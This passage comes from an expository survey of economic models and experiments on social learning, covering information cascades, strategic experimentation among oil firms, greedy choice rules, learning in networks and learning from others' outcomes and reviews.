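People's excess trust in their own signals doesn't last in a long cascade. The 1992 models imply that one better-informed person can break a cascade of any length. March and Ziegelmeyer list findings that contradict this, from experiments such as *Fragility of Information Cascades*, by Ziegelmeyer, Koessler and colleagues (2010), in which participants reported their beliefs. Long cascades are stable, and even people with better signals that contradict the crowd's choice don't break them. Participants also grow more confident in the crowd's choice as they see more people make it. Some of this confidence is reasonable if earlier people sometimes break cascades by mistake, since a long unbroken run is then better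 evidence than a short one. But confidence would also grow if people counted each copied choice as a new signal.

That kind of double counting can make watching others harmful. Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018) had four people choose at a time, with each group seeing the choices of the groups before it. All four people in the second group use the first group's choices, so a person in the third group who adds up all the choices she sees counts the first group's signals many times. To correct for this, she should sometimes go against what the earliest people chose. Subjects rarely did, and they would have earned more by ignoring everyone else.

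### The same group, again and again

In all these experiments, each person makes one choice per round. In *Learning Through Imitation* (2026), Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues had groups of eight students guess the same urn's colour twenty times. The urn held six balls of one colour and four of the other, and each student got a new private draw after every guess. Students earned $20 if one randomly chosen guess was right and $5 if not. Depending on the group, they saw the other members' guesses, their draws, both, or neither.

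Students who saw everybody's draws were right about 5 percentage points more often when they also saw the guesses. The guesses added no information, so a rational student would have done equally well without them, and students who copied each other or counted the same evidence twice might even have done worse with them. The improvement was clearest when the numbers of red and green draws were close, where 79 per cent chose the leading colour if they saw the guesses and 73 per cent if they didn't. When one colour was well ahead, students largely ignored what the others did.

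The likely reason is that counting is tiring and people make mistakes, so a neighbour's guess is an easy check on one's own. In Agranov and colleagues' simple rule, a student adds up two influences, the lead of one colour over the other (divided by a power of the number of draws) and the last guess of one randomly chosen member, and then chooses with some random error. Their example uses a weight of ½ on the lead, a weight of 1 on the other member's guess, and the square root as the power. Suppose that 44 of 80 draws are red after ten rounds. Students who see only the draws would then choose red 61 per cent of the time. If they could also see each other's guesses and the tally didn't change, the share would settle at about 66 per cent. Copying helps because each guess is already more likely to be right than wrong.

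Both stronger and weaker students gained. Agranov and colleagues sorted them by a short intelligence test. Among the lower scorers, those who relied more on others' guesses when the draws were close were right 86 per cent of the time, against 70 per cent for those who relied on them less. Among the higher scorers, the figures were 91 and 81 per cent. This comparison doesn't prove that copying caused the difference, since students who copied more may also have been more attentive. The main comparison also has a weakness, because the pandemic moved all three sessions with draws alone online, while half of the eight sessions with draws and guesses were in a laboratory. But where the two settings could be compared directly, the results were almost the same.

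Students who saw only each other's guesses were more like the diners and farmers. They did better than students who saw nothing from others, and by round 13 they were more often right than the isolated students were in round 20. They did worse than students who saw the draws. Groups of eight were right about 10 percentage points more often than groups of four when the draws were public, but the two sizes did equally well when only guesses were visible. This resembles a theoretical result that adding people to such a group barely speeds up its learning in the long run, although twenty rounds is a short test. Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2020) ran a similar repeated game with pairs and found no significant difference in accuracy between people who saw their partner's guesses and people who didn't.

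## From 1999: many experimenters whose results are public

In the urn experiments, every student got a new draw whatever she guessed. With restaurants, drugs and oil fields, however, people learn about an option only if somebody tries it, so a group that shares every result can still learn too little.

### Free-riding and encouragement

Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, modelled several players who face the same two-armed bandit at the same time. One arm has a known average payoff. The other arm's average is unknown but the same for everyone, and all the players see every result. Information is then a *public good*, because everyone can use what any one player finds out. Each player would rather leave the experimenting to others, so together they experiment too little.

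Bolton and Harris also found an effect that counters free-riding, which they called the *encouragement effect*. If a player tries the unknown arm today and does well, the others become more hopeful and try it more, and she learns from their results. This gives her a reason to keep experimenting beyond the point where she would stop if alone, but it only partly offsets the free-riding.

Their model is hard to solve because payoffs fluctuate continuously, so they studied only equilibria in which all players behave alike. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) uses a simpler version, which made it possible to also study equilibria in which players behave differently.

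### An old oil field and a new site

Suppose several oil companies each divide their effort between an old field and a new site. Full-time work at the old field earns 1 a year for certain. The new site is either good for everyone or bad for everyone. If it is bad, nobody finds anything. If it is good, a company working there full time makes a find worth 20 once every ten years on average, which averages 2 a year. Finds come at random, the companies see each other's work and finds, and they discount future income at 10 per cent a year.

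The first find proves that the site is good, and all the companies move there for good. Until then, each year without a find is bad news. A company that searches for a short time dt at a good site has a probability of 0.1 × dt of finding something, so after A company-years of search without success, Bayes' rule gives

odds that the site is good = starting odds × e^(−0.1A).

If the odds start at 1, ten company-years without a find bring them down to 0.37, a probability of 27 per cent.

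A company that cares only about current income leaves the new site once the probability p that it is good falls below ½, because it earns 2p a year there on average and 1 at the old field. A company that plans ahead stays longer, because a find would raise its income by 1 a year for ever, which is worth 10 today. A year of searching costs it 1 − 2p in income and has a 0.1p chance of a find. A lone company should therefore search as long as 1 − 2p is less than 0.1p × 10 = p, that is, until p falls to 1/3.

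If N companies maximise their joint income, a find is worth 10 to each of them, so they search until 1 − 2p = Np, or p = 1/(N + 2). Four cooperating companies stop at 1/6. The general formula, with s for the safe income, g for the average income from a good site, r for the discount rate and λ for the rate of finds, is

p* = rs / ((r + Nλ)(g − s) + rs).

If each of the four companies instead acts for itself, the last one to search is in the same position as a lone company, because nobody else's search will help it. So nobody searches once the probability is below 1/3, however many companies there are. The encouragement effect is missing here because a company can encourage the others only by making a find, and after a find it has nothing left to learn from them. Keller and Rady (2010) showed that the effect returns in every equilibrium of this type when one success doesn't settle the question.

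Free-riding also slows the search before it stops. Only one equilibrium has the companies all behaving alike and responding only to the current probability. In it, when the probability is below about 48 per cent, each of the four splits its effort so that the others are just willing to search a little. At 40 per cent, each spends less than 5 per cent of its time at the new site, and the four together search at less than a fifth of the speed of one company on its own.

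| | Probability at which search ends | Chance of giving up on a good site | Years without a find for the probability to fall from 50% to 40% | Steady yearly income worth the same to each company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company alone | 1/3 | 50% | 4.1 | 1.13 |
| Four, each for itself | 1/3 | 50% | 6.1 | 1.15 |
| Four that cooperate | 1/6 | 20% | 1.0 | 1.27 |

(The odds start at 1 in every row.) Over this range, four companies that can watch each other learn more slowly than one company working alone. Each is still slightly better off than it would be on its own, but it gains less than a fifth of what it would gain by cooperating. Even cooperating companies sometimes abandon a good site, for the same reason as Rothschild's shopkeeper.

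### Taking turns

The companies can do better if they behave differently from one another. Keller and colleagues studied equilibria in which each company, at any given probability, works full time at either the old field or the new site. One company can't do all of the late searching while the other rests, because the resting company would be better off and would want to search again while the probability was still fairly high. Its rival would then prefer to rest, so this arrangement can't be an equilibrium. The companies therefore have to swap roles at least once.

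With the numbers above and two companies, both search in the most lopsided equilibrium until the probability falls to 46 per cent. The second company then continues alone to 44 per cent, and the first takes over down to 1/3. They reach 1/3 in about six years, compared with seven for a lone company. If they swap more often and share the burden more evenly, they search faster and earn more in total. They still stop at 1/3, because with a limited number of swaps one of them must be the last to search.

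The companies can go further if they take turns for ever, each turn shorter than the one before, so that nobody is ever last. A company that skips its turn leaves the probability too high for the next company to begin, and so loses the benefit of the others' future search. Keller and colleagues proved that such an arrangement can bring the stopping point as close to the cooperative one as you like. However, only one company searches at a time in the later stages, so the information still arrives too slowly. Agreeing on an endless series of shrinking turns also seems a lot to ask of real companies.

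In *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players*, Das, Klein and Schmid (2019) gave two players different technologies for exploring the risky arm. All the equilibria they consider involve the same amount of experimentation, but in some the answer is likely to come sooner. All of these results assume that players respond only to the current probability. Theorists have found strategies that overcome free-riding when players can also react to how others behaved in the past, for instance by refusing to search after somebody else has shirked.

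### Oil wells as experiments

Oil exploration also provides some of the best field evidence. An exploratory well is an expensive experiment, and neighbouring tracts tend to have similar geology, so a firm can learn a good deal from the well next door. Hendricks and Porter, in *The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts* (1996), studied 2,255 leases off the coasts of Texas and Louisiana that the United States government sold between 1954 and 1979. A firm that hadn't started drilling within five years lost its lease.

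Their model has two firms with neighbouring leases. In each quarter, either firm can drill or wait for the other. Drilling brings an average profit of about $3.65 million in 1972 dollars. If the neighbour drills first, its well comes up dry about half the time, and the waiting firm can then save the $1.5 million that its own well would have cost. Seeing the neighbour's result is therefore worth about $0.75 million. Waiting a quarter costs about 1 per cent of the profit, or $0.0365 million. The two balance when the neighbour drills with probability

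0.0365 / (0.99 × 0.75), or about 5 per cent a quarter.

If both firms drill with this probability, there is a 15 per cent chance that neither drills before the last quarter of the lease, when both do. A single owner of both leases would drill one immediately and use the result to decide at once whether to drill the other.

The data show a similar delay. In areas with more than twenty tracts, firms drilled 32 per cent of the tracts in the first year. Of those still undrilled, they drilled 23 per cent in the second year, 15 in the third, 17 in the fourth and 30 in the fifth. Firms drill the most promising tracts first, which can explain why the drilling rate fell early on but not why it rose at the end. They probably weren't waiting for a better price, because real oil and gas prices barely moved for most of the period. The tracts they drilled in the final year were noticeably poorer, and they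 never drilled 24 per cent of the tracts, despite having paid large sums for the leases.

A deadline can also produce a late rush if firms like to put off spending money, so the shape of the curve is not proof of free-riding. Hendricks and Porter found more direct signs that firms learn from their neighbours. A firm's bid for a tract was a good predictor of whether it drilled there early in the lease, but a poor one later, when there were wells nearby to learn from. Firms were also more likely to drill where their neighbours had drilled a lot, but the number of successful wells mattered less than the total, which is awkward for this account. This is perhaps because firms can see a neighbour's rig long before they learn what it has found.

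Firms could have agreed on who would drill first, and joint bids for leases were usually legal. Hendricks and Porter suggest that firms read the same seismic surveys differently and so disagreed about what each should get. Firms may also have feared revealing their methods to competitors in the next auction. Hendricks and Kovenock (1989), in *Asymmetric information, information externalities, and efficiency*, had shown that such private information can lead firms to drill too much in areas they believe are likely to hold a large pool of oil, and too little elsewhere. Clear property rights and bargaining can cure the underdrilling but not the overdrilling, because firms have a reason to hide what they know.

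### What free-riding cost in the North Sea

In *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry*, Hodgson (2024) estimated the cost of the problem using data on British wells drilled from 1964 to 1990. The government divided the sea into blocks of about 22 by 18 kilometres and licensed them to firms. About one exploratory well in five found oil, and the chances of success on neighbouring blocks had a correlation of 0.47. Firms had to publish their results, but only after about five years.

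A successful well made the firm that drilled it more likely to drill again nearby. It also made other firms more likely to drill there, but the effect was only 20 to 50 per cent as strong. From this difference, Hodgson estimated that a firm had a 64 per cent chance of learning a rival's result before its official release. Firms also explored a block more readily when they held more of the blocks around it.

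Hodgson then simulated the industry with firms that expected to learn nothing more from their rivals and so had no reason to wait for them. These firms explored about a year and a half sooner. They drilled 7.7 per cent more exploratory wells but developed almost 70 per cent more blocks, and the industry's total surplus (revenue minus costs, before discounting) rose by 52 per cent. If firms had instead kept to their old drilling rules but seen every result immediately, the surplus would have risen by about 23 per cent, since they would have wasted fewer wells on blocks that others knew to be poor.

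These two gains pull policy in opposite directions, because publishing results sooner also gives firms more reason to wait. It is unclear from Hodgson's simulations which effect is larger. Discounted surplus falls by 12 per cent when firms see all results and adjust their behaviour, but rises by 28 per cent when the secrecy period is cut to zero and firms also adjust. In the same set of policy simulations, surplus is also higher with a secrecy period of seven and a half years than with the actual five. The simulated industry develops fewer blocks than the real one did, which is another reason not to rely on the exact percentages. Licensing firms to explore adjacent blocks avoids the dilemma, because more of what a well reveals then concerns the firm's own licences, but the gain in his simulation was only 4 per cent.

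### When each person chooses only once

A diner who visits once has even less reason to experiment than an oil company, so she chooses the option with the best record so far. Computer scientists call this the *greedy* rule.

In the opening example, where the arms succeed 70 and 50 per cent of the time, a single trial of each left a 15 per cent chance that people would never return to the good arm. With ten trials of each, the chance that the good arm fails all ten is only six in a million.

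In 2023, Banihashem and colleagues showed that this greatly understates the danger. Even if the good arm succeeds in some of its initial trials, people abandon it for ever if the bad arm's average stays above its average from then on. Suppose the good arm succeeds in only four of its ten trials and the bad arm in six. People choose the bad arm, and its average drifts towards 50 per cent. The chance that it ever falls to 40 per cent, which might send them back, is only 18 per cent. Across all such cases, people abandon the good arm for ever at least 2.6 per cent of the time. More initial trials make this rare when one arm is much better, but it remains a real risk when the two are close.

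People may not judge options by their averages alone. Banihashem and colleagues therefore let each person value an arm that has averaged a over n trials at anything between

a − √(η/n) and a + √(η/n),

where η measures how far people may stray from the evidence. With η = 1, an arm that has averaged 0.6 over 100 trials could seem worth anything from 0.5 to 0.7. People can differ from one another, be more generous to one arm than the other, or give more weight to recent results. For any fixed η, the line still has a positive chance of almost never choosing the better arm, so its regret grows in proportion to time.

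Optimism helps because people who value an arm at the top of its range are more willing to choose arms that have rarely been tried. The chance of failure shrinks exponentially as η rises. To make it negligible, η has to grow with the logarithm of the number of people, as it does in UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm. Pessimists, however mild or severe, fail about as often as people who go by the average.

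A few optimists are nearly as good as a whole line of them. If a fraction q of people are optimists, the regret over T people is at most of the order of

T × e^(−cη) + η/q,

where c is a positive constant. Making optimists ten times rarer multiplies only the second term, which doesn't grow with the length of the line. Their reviews are public, so everyone else benefits from their experiments. A website can't easily turn its users into optimists, but it can choose what to show them, and from 2014 economists worked out how to use this to make people explore.

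### When the greedy rule works

In all of these examples, trying one arm tells people nothing about the other, but in some problems it does. Suppose everyone knows that one restaurant pleases 70 per cent of its diners and the other 50 per cent, but not which is which. If people settle on the worse one, its average approaches 50 per cent, and they can tell from that alone that they chose wrongly. They learn almost equally fast wherever they eat, and the expected number of visits to the worse restaurant stays bounded however long the line of diners.

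Now suppose they know that the Harbour pleases 60 per cent, and that the Lantern pleases either 70 or 50 per cent. If the Lantern is the better one, people who have given up on it can eat at the Harbour for ever without finding out. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) studied cases where people know that the true averages belong to some finite list of possibilities. They proved that average regret under the greedy rule then shrinks to zero exactly when the true average of any inferior option is enough to show that it is inferior. They call a version of this condition *partial identifiability*. If it fails, regret grows in proportion to time.

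The condition is so strong that nearly any other rule would also succeed where it holds. The greedy rule therefore works only on problems that are easy anyway, at least by this rough measure of success. The condition fails for the seller who drifts to a price of 1, where both possible demand formulas predict the same sales.

Differences between customers can also take the place of deliberate experiments. Suppose the Lantern has an undeserved bad record and most diners avoid it, but some people live next door and still find it worth a visit. If others can tell how much of a review is due to the short walk, those visits eventually correct the record. The 2023 paper reviews proofs by several groups that the greedy rule can do nearly as well as the best algorithms in such cases. The proofs assume that rewards depend on customers' characteristics in a simple linear way, which lets people apply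 one customer's experience to another, and that those characteristics vary enough. Banihashem and colleagues call both assumptions very strong. The second fails, for example, if customers differ only in where they live and everybody lives equally far from both restaurants.

The greedy rule can also do well when there are a great many options. If a million diners have far more than a thousand restaurants to choose from, with qualities spread evenly from terrible to excellent, they can drop any place that disappoints them, because even if they abandon the best restaurant, many others are almost as good.

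### Several choices each

Most people eat out more than once, but as the 2026 paper by Banihashem and colleagues showed, this doesn't remove the failure.

To see how little it can help, suppose everyone knows that the Harbour serves a good meal half the time. Nobody knows anything about the Lantern, so at first any success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Its true rate is 70 per cent. Visitors come to town one after another, and each eats ten meals. The first visitor starts at the Lantern, because she can go back if it turns out well. If her first meal there is bad, which happens 30 per cent of the time, her estimate of its success rate drops to one third. A second try would give her, on average, a sixth of a good meal less than the Harbour would. Even with nine meals left, the chance of discovering a good restaurant is worth slightly less than that, so she eats the rest of her meals at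 the Harbour. Each later visitor has the same information and ten meals ahead of her, and she also eats only at the Harbour, so nobody tries the better restaurant again.

The general proof uses a more extreme run of bad luck. If the better arm does so badly at the start that it would still look worse than the other arm even if one person succeeded with it on every choice, nobody will try it again. The probability of such a start is always positive, but it shrinks exponentially as people get more choices. In the example, it would take ten bad meals in a row, which has a probability of six in a million, although a single bad meal is enough in practice. Banihashem and colleagues leave open how fast the true chance of failure falls.

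The result holds whether people care about their total, best or worst reward. But the proof assumes a small cost for each try. Without that cost, someone who wants only one good meal has no reason to prefer either restaurant once she has had it. If she then picks at random, she keeps producing information about both, and the line eventually learns which is better.

Banihashem and colleagues say that, unlike their visitors, the long-lived players of Bolton and Harris can't fail in this way, because each could find the best arm alone. That is true only if the players are patient enough. The oil companies never leave, but they discount the future, and they give up on a good site half the time.

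The proof works if every visitor sees the number of trials and the average for each arm. It is still an open question what happens when visitors see only part of the record, even if each chooses only once.

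## From 2004: seeing only some predecessors, or only their results

Theorists know more about incomplete records when people have private signals. People seldom see everyone who went before them. They may see a few friends, only the most recent person, or only the results.

### Seeing only the last person

In *Observational learning under imperfect information*, Çelen and Kariv (2004) studied people who see only the choice of the person just before them. The task is the one from their experiment, with signals between −10 and 10. If the first two people choose A, a third person who saw both choices would set his cutoff at −7.5. If he saw only the second choice, he wouldn't know what the first person did, and he would set it at −6.25.

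Later cutoffs still approach −10, but slowly. Someone in nth place breaks with her predecessor roughly one time in n (7.5 per cent of the time in tenth place and just under 1 per cent in hundredth). Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the switching never stops. On average there are about 2.3 switches between the 1,000th person and the 10,000th, and about as many between the 10,000th and the 100,000th. Long uniform spells look like herds, but they all end. The martingale argument that rules out endless switching doesn't apply here, because nobody knows what the previous person knew. Kariv (2005), in *An Experimental Test of Observational Learning Under Imperfect Information*, reports that laboratory subjects in this position imitate even less than the theory predicts.

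Lobel, Acemoglu and colleagues (2011) proved that when the state is fixed, as it is for the diners, a line in which each person sees only the previous person's choice achieves asymptotic learning if and only if signals are unbounded, meaning there is no limit to how strong they can be.

In Smith and Sørensen's bounded example, where no signal favours a restaurant by more than two to one, the chance that a diner is right rises from 58 per cent towards two thirds. That is the same limit as when every diner sees all earlier choices, but here diners never stop switching restaurants, because the chance of a switch shrinks too slowly. Around the hundredth diner, a switch away from the better restaurant has a chance of about 0.6 per cent, and a switch away from the worse one about 1.2 per cent.

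In the unbounded example the line does learn. Suppose that a diner's predecessor is wrong with probability e. She copies him unless her own signal is stronger evidence than his choice. It turns out that she leaves a right choice with probability e² and stays with a wrong one with probability (1 − e)², so her own chance of being wrong is

(1 − e) × e² + e × (1 − e)² = e − e².

This is always less than e. The first diner is wrong 25 per cent of the time, the second 19 per cent, the tenth 7 per cent and the hundredth 0.9 per cent. The error probability falls roughly like 1/n, so the expected number of mistakes grows without limit and learning is not efficient.

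### Which networks allow learning

The same gain at each step works in almost any network. In *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues, 2008; journal version 2011), each person sees the choices of a random set of earlier people and knows who they are. Everyone knows the probabilities that generate these sets, but not whom anyone else saw.

A finite group is *excessively influential* if infinitely many later people have at least some fixed chance of seeing nobody outside it. If such a group exists, learning fails, because those people can draw on only a limited number of signals. If there is none, the network has *expanding observations*, meaning that for any number K, the chance of seeing nobody after the first K people shrinks to zero for later and later people. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that expanding observations and unbounded signals together guarantee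 asymptotic learning.

To see why, suppose that each person copies the most recent person she can see, unless her own signal is stronger, and ignores everyone else. She is then more accurate than the person she observes, by an amount that vanishes only as that person's accuracy approaches 100 per cent. With expanding observations, the chains of people who improve on each other keep getting longer, so accuracy approaches 100 per cent. A rational person who uses everything she sees is at least as accurate.

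The condition is mild enough to hold even if everyone watches the same celebrity for ever, as long as each person also sees somebody recent. In some models where people follow rules of thumb, a small "royal family" whom everyone watches prevents learning. Rational people adjust for the fact that everybody else has watched the royal family too.

The condition can still fail in networks that look well connected. Suppose diner n sees each earlier diner with probability 1/(n − 1). She sees one person on average, but about 37 per cent of the time she sees nobody. In the unbounded example she is then wrong a quarter of the time, so the overall error rate never falls below 9 per cent. If the probability is 1/√(n − 1) instead, the number of people she sees grows with n and the error rate tends to zero. Kartik and colleagues showed that expanding observations are also enough for learning when there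 are more than two states, provided that excludability holds.

### People who happen to see nothing

With bounded signals, learning fails in most networks. Acemoglu and colleagues proved this for networks in which people see all their predecessors, at most one other person, or a fixed number of randomly chosen predecessors.

Bounded signals are enough if some people see less. Suppose that person n sees nobody with probability r(n) and sees everybody otherwise. If r(n) shrinks to zero but its sum is infinite, as with 1/n, the chance of a right choice approaches one. Those who see nobody follow their own signals, and their choices eventually show whether a herd is wrong. Peres and colleagues later studied a similar arrangement, but it required such people to ignore good evidence. The result here also holds if they see some choices, as long as those choices are too weak as evidence to outweigh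 every possible signal.

It matters that nobody can predict who these people will be. If every prime-numbered diner sees nobody, those diners keep making mistakes at the first diner's rate, so the chance of a right choice doesn't approach one as the line grows.

### Not knowing what others saw

In these networks, what one person sees reveals nothing about what others saw. *Information diffusion in networks through social learning* (Lobel and Sadler, 2015) drops this assumption. In its example, one restaurant has a long queue and another is nearly empty. If the people in the queue arrived one by one, some of them probably had good reasons for joining. If they all followed a guide off a tour bus, the queue is evidence of at most one person's opinion.

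Lobel and Sadler measure how badly such a group can do by comparing it with an imagined expert who always has one of the two strongest signals available to anyone. Information *diffuses* if people late in the line do at least as well as this expert, and it *aggregates* if they achieve asymptotic learning. If a few people can judge a new technology with 95 per cent accuracy and the rest know nothing, a group in which everyone ends up 95 per cent accurate has diffused information without aggregating it. In the herds of 1992, information diffuses but does not aggregate. When people's views of the network are independent, information diffuses exactly when observations are expanding.

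When those views are correlated, even diffusion can fail in a well-connected network. In one of their examples, people arrive in groups, each twice as large as the last. One member of each group sees nobody. Every other member sees two people from the previous group, the one who saw nobody and one of the others, but can't tell which is which. When the two disagree, their choices cancel out and she uses her own signal. With the signals from the unbounded example, accuracy levels off at about 90 per cent. If people could identify the better-informed neighbour, accuracy would approach 100 per cent.

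Another example has two equally likely cases. In one, everyone sees the person just before them. In the other, the chain breaks now and then, and a few people have to rebuild it. Each of them sees one predecessor, concludes that the chain is probably intact, and copies too readily. Their reasoning is correct given what they know, but the chain recovers too little information before most people rely on it.

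Seeing more people's choices doesn't always help. Suppose that thousands of people each saw only the first diner's choice, and later diners see those thousands but not the first. For some signals, if the first diner was wrong, her choice offsets the crowd's private signals and it splits evenly. A later diner can infer from the even split that the first diner was wrong, but not which restaurant she chose, so even a huge crowd gives no information about which restaurant is better.

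Such failures occur only when people have very different beliefs about the network. Information still diffuses if each person has a long chain of predecessors that everyone knows about, or if seeing a neighbour reveals little about the network behind that neighbour. The second condition holds when newcomers are more likely to watch people who already have many links, a pattern often used to describe real networks. An internet outage that affects everyone alike does no lasting harm to diffusion either. Lobel and Sadler suggest that social media may spread information partly by showing who is connected to whom.

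In *Preferences, Homophily, and Social Learning*, Lobel and Sadler (2016) found a trade-off in choosing neighbours when people's tastes differ. The choices of someone with similar tastes are more useful than those of someone with different tastes. But the choices of several similar people soon become redundant, while those of dissimilar people are more independent of one another.

### Would more links help?

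The links among a person's predecessors can help or harm her when she sees their choices, but wouldn't matter to her if she saw all their signals. In *Information Aggregation and Social Networks*, Noguchi, Sato and colleagues (2026) measure how often the last person in a finite line is right. They compare a *complete network*, in which everyone sees all earlier choices, with a *star*, in which only the last person does.

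Take three people with signals that are right 90 per cent of the time, who choose L when undecided. In the star, the first two choices reveal both signals and the third person is right 97.2 per cent of the time. In the complete network, if the first chooses L, the second chooses L whatever her signal, and the third is right only 93.6 per cent of the time. Noguchi and colleagues call the star's advantage the *responsiveness effect*, because people who see less respond more to their own signals. (Ali's responsiveness was a property of the decision, not of the network.)

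Now suppose that there are three signals:

| Signal | Probability in state H | Probability in state L |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 10% | 40% |
| Good | 80% | 60% |
| Conclusive | 10% | 0% |

In the star, a choice of H may come from a good signal or a conclusive one. In the complete network, a second person who chooses H after the first chose L must have had the conclusive signal, and the third person knows this. The complete network now does better, with 77.05 per cent against 76.6. This is the *overturning effect*, named after Smith and Sørensen's overturning principle.

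Neither network is best in general. Noguchi and colleagues proved that if the last person sees everybody, any pattern of links among the earlier people is the single best one for some priors and signals. A new link never hurts the person who gets it, since she can ignore it, but it can change what her choice reveals to others.

They also calculated the best number of guinea pigs to put at the start of the line. Suppose that a signal is conclusive with probability ε and otherwise right with probability p. Letting everyone see everything is best for the last person if ε is more than

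p(2p − 1) / (p + 2(1 − p)²).

With p = 0.7, this is 32 per cent. If ε is below about 12 per cent and the line has an odd number of people, everyone but the last should choose blind, however long the line is. If ε is between about 12 and 32 per cent, the best number of guinea pigs is between the two extremes. This calculation ignores what the guinea pigs lose.

The pattern of who sees whom can waste information even when people announce their exact beliefs. Noguchi and colleagues cite work by Krishna Dasaratha and Kevin He on people who see several neighbours but not the predecessor those neighbours all saw. If signals are normally distributed and each of K neighbours combines a signal of their own with the predecessor's, their announcements together carry as much information as 4K/(K + 1) independent signals. That is 2.7 signals for two neighbours and 3.6 for ten, and it stays below 4 however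 many neighbours there are. The neighbours' own errors average out, but the predecessor's error is in every announcement, and an observer who can't see the predecessor can't remove it.

### Seeing results but not choices

A parent may know which of his child's friends have been ill but not which are vaccinated. Few illnesses could mean that the disease is mild, so he needn't vaccinate, or that it is highly infectious but most of the friends are vaccinated, so he should. *Sequential Social Learning from Outcomes* (Danenberg and Wolitzky, 2026) studies people who decide in turn, have private signals, and see all earlier results but not earlier choices. It leaves out the protection that vaccinated children give to others, so that parents affect each other only through information.

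Suppose that a child's chance of falling ill is as follows.

| | Mild disease | Highly infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| Not vaccinated | 80% | 90% |
| Vaccinated | 10% | 20% |

If parents could see who was vaccinated, they would soon learn from the results whether the disease is mild or highly infectious. But suppose they see only the results, and their private signals lead exactly 3/7 of them (43 per cent) to vaccinate if the disease is mild and 4/7 (57 per cent) if it is highly infectious. Then half the children fall ill in either case. The next parent learns nothing from the results, so the public belief doesn't change and later parents face the same situation. This is a new form of the confounded learning in the Texas drivers example, where nobody could see the drivers' destinations.

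Danenberg and Wolitzky call this *oppositional confounding*. It can arise when the action and the state push the result in opposite directions and the action matters more. Here vaccination reduces illness, infectiousness increases it, and a vaccinated child in a bad epidemic is still safer than an unvaccinated one in a mild epidemic. For the illness rates to match, the share who vaccinate must be 1/7 (about 14 percentage points) higher when the disease is highly infectious. Private signals must be accurate enough to make parents' behavior differ this much. If the signals are weak, no public belief produces this gap, and parents always learn.

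*Match confounding* arises when actions that suit the state are more likely to succeed. Suppose that a crop succeeds three times in four if the farmer uses the right planting method for the local soil and one time in four otherwise. If the public odds are even and signals are equally accurate in both states, the same share of farmers choose correctly whichever method is right, so the success rate is the same in both states and doesn't reveal the right method. This confounded belief exists however weak the signals are, but weak signals make it unstable. If the public belief moves slightly towards one method, nearly everybody adopts it, and the harvests then show whether it works. If signals are accurate, most farmers still follow their own, so the harvests stay nearly uninformative and the belief can settle at even odds.

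In these two examples, private beliefs are spread over a range around one half. The table shows how often people are right in the long run, for the worst-case starting belief outside a negligible set.

| Accuracy of the strongest signal | Vaccination | Planting |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 65% | 58% | 100% |
| 70% | 63% | 60% |
| 80% | 73% | 65% |
| 90% | 83% | 70% |
| 100% | 93% | 75% |

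Better private information can therefore leave everybody worse off. This reverses Smith and Sørensen's result for people who see choices. Strong signals break wrong herds, but they also make choices harder to predict from the record, and someone who sees only results has to predict the choices to interpret those results. A cascade does no harm here, because when everyone is known to be choosing the same action, each result is clear evidence about the state.

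Danenberg and Wolitzky suggest that personalised news could have this effect. Parents can estimate how many others vaccinate when they all hear the same public health advice, but not when each has a different source. The argument depends on there being only two possible results. With three or more, several probabilities would have to match at a single public belief, which happens only by coincidence. So parents who see how ill each child is would usually learn, unless vaccination and infectiousness affect severity only through whether the child catches the disease.

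### When accurate signals help instead

Wolitzky's *Learning from Others' Outcomes* (2018) had reached the opposite conclusion in a similar setting. In the model, farmers arrive steadily and in such large numbers that chance does not affect the totals. Each sees the harvests of a few earlier farmers picked at random, but not their methods or the order in which they planted. Each then decides whether to use half a teaspoon of fertilizer per maize plant instead of a whole one. In western Kenya, according to a study he cites, switching to half would raise farmers' net income by about a quarter.

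Suppose that a crop fails 10 per cent of the time with a full teaspoon, and with half a teaspoon either 20 per cent (in which case the saving is worth it) or 30 per cent (in which case it isn't). If x₁ is the share who use half when it is worthwhile and x₀ the share when it isn't, the two failure rates are

0.1 + 0.1x₁ and 0.1 + 0.2x₀.

If all farmers chose correctly, x₁ would be 1 and x₀ would be 0. Crops would then fail more often when half a teaspoon was the right choice, so a good harvest would be evidence against using less. But farmers who begin with little information use half about equally often whether or not it is the right choice, so a good harvest is evidence for using less. To reach the point where everyone chooses correctly, the population would have to pass through a point where x₁ = 2x₀ and harvests carry no information. It can't, because farmers near that point learn almost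 nothing from harvests and go back to what they would have done at the start. They keep making mistakes however many harvests each one sees.

Accurate private signals solve this problem by starting the population beyond that point. If the farmers begin at even odds and follow their tips, x₁ is more than twice x₀ when the tips are right more than two-thirds of the time.

Danenberg and Wolitzky trace the difference to what people see. Without private signals, someone who knows the whole sequence of results can work out every earlier choice, so private signals create the confusion. Someone who sees a random sample doesn't know what the people in it had seen, so the confusion exists even without private signals, and good ones reduce it. Nobody has yet analysed the case in between, where people decide one at a time and see only a sample of earlier results.

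Wolitzky also found that farmers who see enough harvests do learn about an innovation that costs more but may raise yields. This may help explain why cheaper but slightly worse methods are rare, though he notes that there could be many other reasons. In a review of 2,128 estimates of the cost-effectiveness of medical innovations, 72 per cent were for innovations that raised both cost and quality, and only 1.6 per cent were for innovations that lowered both.

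### Reviews by people who chose to buy

Shoppers who read online reviews see results, and they know that every reviewer bought the product. But buyers tend to be people who expected to like the product, and earlier reviews affect who expects to like it. Daron Acemoglu, Ali Makhdoumi, Azarakhsh Malekian and Asuman Ozdaglar studied this *selection effect* in 2022.

Suppose that half of shoppers are keen on blenders and always buy one, while the rest buy only if the blender is probably good. Keen buyers like a good blender 90 per cent of the time and a bad one 70 per cent. The others like a good one 70 per cent of the time and a bad one 30 per cent. The share of favourable reviews is then:

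| | Good reputation, so everyone buys | Poor reputation, so only keen shoppers buy |
|---|---|---|
| Good blender | 80% | 90% |
| Bad blender | 50% | 70% |

When a bad blender loses its reputation, its reviews improve, so someone who took them at face value might think it had got better. A rational shopper who sees all the reviews in order can work out who was buying at each point and correct for it. If the site shows only the overall share of favourable reviews, she has less information, since in the long run that share is 80 per cent for a good blender and 70 per cent for a bad one.

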